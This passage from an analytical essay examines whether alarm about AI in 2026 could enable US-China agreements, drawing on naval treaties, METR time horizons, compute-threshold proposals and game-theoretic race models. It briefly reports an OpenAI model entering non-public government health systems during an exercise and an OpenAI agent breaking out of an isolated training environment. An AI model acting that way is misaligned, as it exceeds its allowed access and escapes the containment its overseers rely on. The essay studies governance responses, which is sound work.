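The first international response came 17 days after the resignation. Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and China's foreign ministry calls the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments confirmed the channel the next day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

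Several commentators compared the channel to the hotline of 1963, which came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Seventeen days would be far quicker, but governments do not arrange a state visit in two weeks, and Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May. The alarm may have pushed AI up an agenda that officials were already preparing. It did not persuade Trump to accept limits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that, at the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

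In a speech in New York on 10 November about the next meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for an alert or what the other side should do on receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

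OpenAI had already disclosed that during an internal exercise in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear from the arrangements announced so far whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would require a call to Beijing.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. At the summit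 the same day, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but EconoTimes' summary of the Chinese account does not support this.

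A promise to keep humans involved in major operations would be a sacrifice only for a government that intended to leave them out, and Bessent described no way to check it. Xi and President Biden had already made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement followed no particular shock and came while the AI summits were moving away from safety, so agreements of this type evidently don't need public alarm.

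Meanwhile, competition intensified. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the race would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

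By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a new limit that clearly required it to give something up, so no restraint window had opened between them by the definition used for the naval powers. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the dialogue could still produce more. The closest parallel among earlier shocks is the notification convention after Chernobyl, which had a text, a reporting threshold and legal force within about six months.

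### Downs's three conditions

Downs expected attention to fade when a problem hurts only a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or someone powerful, and when it is not exciting. AI meets the first condition only in part, meets the second easily, and fits the third least well.

AI's present harms fall on a minority of people, such as workers whose jobs it replaces and households near large data centres. Extinction would affect everyone, but nobody suffers from it beforehand. In this respect it resembles the naval race of 1921. Downs's condition that only a minority suffers from the problem could stop holding if the harm spread. CBS News found that Americans were concerned about losing jobs to AI, and a fall in employment across many professions would hurt far more than the roughly 15 per cent of the population that Downs had in mind. Data centres may also sustain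 some local attention. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent opposed one in their own community, and 30 per cent of registered voters told Gallup that the issue was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

Many people benefit from AI. In the 2025 YouGov survey, most respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity, yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Drivers in the 1970s likewise benefited from the cars that caused smog. The companies and investors who profit from AI are powerful, and both governments regard it as a source of national strength. Limits on AI could therefore meet resistance from the industry and from within governments, as limits on cruisers did, and possibly from users as well.

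On the third condition, Lambert argues that fear is the simplest story and one that people cannot look away from. Human extinction is a more exciting subject than cruiser tonnage, but there is little to film, and Lambert's account includes years of similar warnings that hardly anyone noticed. A second or third resignation is also less interesting than the first. The subject could stay exciting because AI companies release new products and report new incidents every few weeks, whereas little happened to battleships between conferences. But the work of restraint, such as agreeing on test methods or defining a reportable incident, is likely to bore most readers, as the yardstick for cruisers did.

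### Which stage the evidence fits

The events of September 2026 look most like the beginning of Downs's second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. There was plenty of alarm, and it followed a dramatic series of events. But it was not quite a discovery, since most Americans had held similar views a year earlier, and there are few signs of euphoria. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. People who doubt that anyone competent is in charge may press less hard for a solution, or they may distrust the companies enough to demand one, which Downs's theory does not account for.

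It is not clear that the United States has reached the third stage, in which people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Trump's objection to guardrails and Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead are both arguments about what the country would lose, but both men held these views before the alarm. Among the public, 86 per cent accepted slower development in return for safety standards, but pollsters have not yet asked them to accept a particular loss, such as a more expensive chatbot or a Chinese lead in some field.

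The summits after 2023 suggest a complete cycle of alarm, a burst of official activity, decline and a few surviving institutions. If so, the second alarm began less than three and a half years after the first, with public concern no lower than before. A repeated rise and fall, like the one Holt and Barkemeyer found in news coverage of climate change, describes this better than a single cycle, although Downs accepted that a problem could occasionally return to prominence. This pattern rests on only two peaks, and the second has lasted just three months.

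## What a short window would mean for the timing of AI agreements

The naval powers could take more than three years to agree on a treaty without its terms going out of date, because battleships changed little between 1919 and 1922. AI models change a good deal in a few months, so the terms of an AI agreement could be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating it, even if governments stayed willing to accept limits for as long as they did after 1918.

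METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by *time horizon*, a measure its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated how long a task could be before a model failed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes itself.

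The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies horizons by 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The table applies this to the time between each of three earlier shocks and an agreement.

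| Delay | Earlier case | Growth in horizon | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Chernobyl to the accident conventions | 2.6 times | 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks |
| 9 months | Cuban missile crisis to the test ban | 5.7 times | 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks |
| 39 months | Armistice to the Washington treaty | About 1,800 times | About 49,000 hours, or 25 working years |

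The last row illustrates how doubling works and is not a forecast. It assumes almost eleven more doublings at the same rate, and it would be impractical for METR to time people on a task that takes 25 years. Small errors also grow over so many doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But with a change of 10 per cent either way, horizons could grow by a factor of anywhere from about 920 to 4,200 over 39 months, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 over five months. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

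A horizon 2.6 times as long also doesn't make a model 2.6 times as useful or as dangerous. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress on tasks a computer can check may not carry over to work that needs judgement.

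Even the shorter delays are enough to cause problems. If a negotiation took nine months, the agreement would probably cover models noticeably more capable than those the delegates had in mind when they started.

### The technical window

A government that wants to limit AI must be able to check whether its rivals are complying. The *technical window* is the period in which limits could still be verified and enforced, regardless of public opinion. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this period may be ending too. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, but the argument also applies to milder limits that depend on monitoring.

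Barnett starts with a plan for restraint. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of *compute*, the total number of calculations. They would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that could make the limit useless. Barnett then lists, in four groups, fifteen ways such a plan could become harder or impossible.

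The hardware group is about losing track of chips. Most AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, and only a few factories make the best chips. Smuggling, ordinary sales to small buyers and government stockpiling could spread the chips too widely to count. Someone could also find a way to fool the monitoring equipment, or rivals might suspect that someone has.

Training thresholds can lose their effect even if inspectors count every chip, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over 39 months, it would fall by a factor of about 36 to 600,000, so nobody can say with much confidence how long a given threshold would work. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors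 monitor.

The group on dangerous models covers systems that could cause a catastrophe or help build another system that could. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted its copy of a model would have no way to prove to a rival that no other copy existed.

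The remaining obstacles are political. Businesses and armies may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, governments may refuse inspection or enforcement, and a war between the United States and China would probably end any talks.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
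| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods | Training across small clusters; failure of research restrictions | – |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can operate on their own | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspection; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements. If they are roughly right, political will can return after it has faded, but knowledge of how to train a dangerous model cheaply can't be taken back. Delaying the 1922 naval treaty would have made it more expensive, but governments could still have scrapped the extra ships in front of witnesses.

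AI that automates AI research would be especially hard to contain, because restrictions on human researchers would no longer achieve much. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) inferred that progress was already about twice as fast and that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress.

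Barnett sees no clear "points of no return" that would warn governments in time, and recommends acting early for that reason. The measures proposed for now stop short of a halt:

- Governments would locate existing chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to report where they are.
- They would use export controls to keep chip production in few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
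- They would pay for research into monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand interference by a state.
- AI companies would have to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, with protection for whistleblowers.
- The United States and China would exchange information, for example on the locations of their large data centres.

Barnett calls the cost relatively small, which may be true for governments, but a chipmaker that lost its smaller customers would probably disagree. Without clear points of no return, advocates could also say for many years that the window is closing, and no one could show that they were wrong.

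### How the two windows can miss each other

An agreement needs both willing governments and enforceable limits. Suppose, using invented figures, that limits on AI remain enforceable for another 30 months and that a shock makes the main rivals willing to sign for 24 months. If the shock comes in month 6, negotiators have the full 24 months. If it comes in month 24, they have only six, which would have been enough for the Chernobyl conventions but not for the test ban. After month 30, even strong public alarm would no longer help. A treaty that took as long as the Washington treaty would miss the deadline whenever the shock came.

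Any plan to wait for a disaster has a serious weakness, because the shock itself may close the technical window. If a model with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) caused a disaster, governments might agree to ban such models only after thousands of people had copies.

Governments could also become willing too early. Barnett says chip monitoring has not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so parts of the technical window are not fully open. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of the AI they already had. An alarm in 2026 might therefore fade before engineers finished the tools for a less painful agreement.

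### Drafting the text in advance

Negotiators could save time by having a treaty ready before the next shock. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, but want a text ready for when they do.

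Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. It would set two thresholds for the number of calculations in a training run:

- Above 10^24, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they could train freely.

Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips at first, and governments would check for banned research through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. People could keep using existing AI models. The limits would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades.

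The Chernobyl conventions and the test ban both suggest that having a draft text ready saves months. Drafting also reveals disagreements early, such as whether inspectors may enter military data centres. Hughes also prepared his plan before the Washington conference, but he was a secretary of state offering to scrap his own country's ships. Scher and colleagues can't offer anything on behalf of a government, and officials may not want to adopt a text from campaigners.

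A draft can also become outdated quickly. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the upper threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year to keep out the same models. If efficiency improves sixtyfold, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^22, close to the level below which the draft allows unmonitored training. The inspection rules and the list of duties would probably last longer than the thresholds, so it may be best to prepare the rules and duties first and fill in the thresholds at the end.

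### A narrow limit and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Governments or companies could instead quickly agree to limit one thing they already know how to measure. A narrow agreement is easier to explain and to finish while people are still alarmed. But competition may then move to whatever remains unlimited, as it moved to cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships in 1922.

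A proposal by OpenAI is a current test of this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

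The proposal came only twelve weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but it did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this the week before. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. If it gives the correct next word a probability of p, its *loss* for that word is −ln(p). Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity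 of 4. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 explains in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

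Loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

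Companies could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. Its perplexity would be higher because it would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared.

Kaplan is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. When naval competition moved from battleships to cruisers, the cruisers were at least no more dangerous, but if Kaplan is right, a narrow AI limit could move competition towards something worse. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single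 AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the pause finding better training methods.

Larsen and colleagues still conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and could be one part of a larger system. Pachocki had also acknowledged several problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and of accounting for progress outside pretraining, and had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan wants to also measure how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

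A limit with more measures would be harder to get around but would take longer to negotiate. The naval powers signed their 1922 treaty without limiting cruiser numbers and fixed much of the problem eight years later. AI companies probably could not leave such a gap open for eight months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet named a limit it would accept, and an agreement between two American companies would not bind China.

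### Building verification first

Governments could use the alarm after a shock to build the means of checking compliance and leave the limits until later. Diplomats would then not need to decide during the alarm exactly how capable a model may be. The test ban talks stalled for years over inspections, so it makes sense to settle inspections early. Reliable monitoring would also be useful for many agreements, including some nobody has thought of yet.

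Some of this work has started inside companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also planned to bring in outside evaluators with about as much access as its own risk teams have.

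Voluntary evaluations of AI companies are still far from arms control inspections. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. It did so even though it had invited METR and wanted to appear open. A Chinese inspector would presumably want to see the same evidence, and the American government would have stronger reasons to withhold it.

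Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That is a good precedent, but those treaties came decades after the first alarm about nuclear weapons, by which time the missiles were well understood.

The other risk is that verification becomes a reason to postpone limits indefinitely. Technicians can always improve a monitoring system, and opponents of restraint can insist that they do. The US-China incident channel could also become a reason for delay, since neither government has yet explained which incidents call for an alert. If alarm about AI fades before the monitoring tools are ready, governments may be able to track an AI race closely but no longer want to stop it.

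### Fixed terms, review dates and the danger of haste

A treaty with an end date commits governments to less, so they may sign it more readily during a brief period of alarm. A scheduled review also gives officials a reason to return to the subject after the public has stopped thinking about it. The Washington treaty had both, and the conference it required helped produce the London treaty.

A fixed term also has drawbacks. Any government that wants to leave can prepare for the final day, as Britain did when it laid down two battleships as soon as the ban on building them ended. A rival may also be less willing to renew the limits by then, as Japan was. With AI, researchers might also spend the whole term improving their methods, so that capabilities jump as soon as the limits expire. Scher and colleagues avoid this by tying the end of their agreement to safety, but a government may hesitate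 to sign an agreement that could last for decades.

Review dates would have to be much closer together than in the naval treaties. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a compute threshold has to halve every two to eight months to restrict the same models. A full diplomatic conference can't meet that often, so the parties would probably need to let a small technical body adjust the threshold within agreed bounds. Some legislatures would resist giving up that power.

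These adjustments also help answer critics who fear that haste produces bad rules. An alarmed government may limit whatever is easiest to count and later find that it no longer matters. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that several jurisdictions were writing laws that assumed progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI, a research group, says that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and that compute has since become a steadily worse guide to capability.

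The risk that rules will become outdated is a strong objection to fixed numerical limits, but a weaker one to negotiating quickly. Slow negotiations can also produce outdated rules, and they give the technology more time to change. The European Union took about three years to agree on its AI Act, though it settled the compute threshold late in that process. The delegates at the Washington Naval Conference worked quickly and set no limit on the number of cruisers, but Britain wanted freedom to build cruisers anyway, so a longer conference might have left the same gap.

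Rushing a rule does the most damage when the rule is hard to correct. An early requirement to report large chip purchases can be repealed if it proves useless, but if a treaty can be amended only with every party's consent, a bad threshold in it could remain for years, and companies would organise their work around it.

### Why another warning might change little

All these choices assume that alarm makes rivals more willing to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, uses a mathematical model of a race to argue that it may not. Two rivals are trying to deploy *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could do all human intellectual work. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

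- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each side.
- I is the leader's investment.

The payoffs to the leader, L, and the follower, F, are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both formulas include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, because an AGI that escapes control would harm everyone. This term cancels when a rival compares L with F to decide whether to lead or follow. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

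For example, let V = 30, π = 0.8 and I = 10, and suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Tan's comparison uses the first two rows of this table.

| Outcome for one side | If D = 100 | If D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −6 | −26 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is better than following by 14 points in both columns, even though it brings an expected loss. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". With D at 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and with D at 200 it extends to 62.5. A warning shot that convinces both sides that a disaster would be twice as bad therefore widens the range in which racing is irrational, without slowing the race.

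A larger D can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, because each then has another reason to get there first. Some AI companies have justified their work this way, and the Soviet Union responded to Hiroshima by speeding up its own bomb project.

The cancellation depends on what the players expect to happen if they wait. Tan studies a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given, so a player that holds back only becomes the follower. If both could hold back and check on each other, the bottom row of the table would matter. Without a deal, a side with an even chance of winning expects −13 when D is 100 and −33 when D is 200. The benefit of a mutual halt therefore rises from 13 to 33, so a warning shot strengthens the case for a treaty.

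Tan partly accepts this. Reliable monitoring would let the leading side slow down while its rival was clearly far behind. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring could cause a sprint, because each side would see that the other was about to finish. Tan also cites a RAND model in which restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. The model starts before the race does, when both sides can still choose to cooperate.

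A warning shot might also change beliefs about π. People already know that extinction would be very bad, so they would probably learn more from an accident about how likely it is. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the value at which leading becomes attractive rises from 12.5 to 25. Tan's formula then implies more caution, because an unsafe AGI is less likely to deliver the prize.

The suicide region also depends on the winner-takes-all assumption. In the example with D at 100, it disappears if the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize. Tan recommends sharing the prize by treaty and making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in about six months, which suggests that a leader might have little time to turn its advantage into lasting control. But if AI started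 to improve itself rapidly, six months might be enough to do so.

Tan's model captures how fear of a shared danger can cancel out between rivals. The expense that helped bring governments to the Washington naval conference in 1921 did not cancel out, since each government paid for its own ships. AI rivals may likewise respond more to the cost of staying in the race than to a shared danger. Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs through liability or prize-sharing, and a restraint window would be the time to make those changes.

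### Whether to talk but not sign

Some analysts accept that governments should discuss AI but think signing limits would be a mistake. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, uses the Washington treaty as a warning. In its account, the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty, and they remained constrained while Japan, which withdrew in 1934, began building without restriction.

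This is partly right, because the treaty moved competition into cruisers, and shipyards and gunmakers lost capacity during the pause. After Japan left, Britain and the United States signed the 1936 treaty, which kept a 35,000-ton limit on battleships while Japan prepared to build much larger ones.

But the dates don't support the main claim. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the treaty still bound all its members until the end of 1936, and both Britain and the United States began new battleships before Japan laid down the Yamato. The 1936 treaty also let its members exceed the limits if an outsider did. The treaty system wasn't the main reason for American weakness either, since Congress had not paid for enough ships to reach the limits.

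R Street blames the failure on weak verification and the mild consequences of defecting. Japan left openly, with two years' notice, so verification was not the problem. R Street's other example, the Soviet Union, fits better. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The treaty had no inspection system, so its failure is a good argument against limits that nobody can check, but not against all limits. R Street also praises the Moscow–Washington hotline as a channel that did not lead to arms control, yet the same governments signed the test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing to set it up.

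The harder question is whether anyone can check limits on AI. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the same case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank. They argue that arms control relies on counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument.

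That argument is convincing about how people use a model but less so about training, which still needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues would count chips and calculations, not models or their uses. This count is a rough and worsening guide to capability, but tonnage was also a poor guide to fighting strength, as the dispute over cruiser guns showed. Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that counting will fail once a dangerous model exists and fits on a few chips. Barnett agrees, and takes it as a reason to act before then.

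Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment instead. They expect China to cheat on any treaty, and point out that Germany broke the Versailles treaty without consequences. But other governments knew about the German violations and chose not to act, so better inspection would not have helped. Export controls also require governments willing to enforce them. They depend on knowing where chips go too, and Dodge and Hochberg describe poor enforcement today, with smuggled servers and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through the cloud. If the United States learned to track chips well enough to deny them to China, it would have solved part of the problem of verifying a treaty, though it would still need China's permission to inspect the chips already there.
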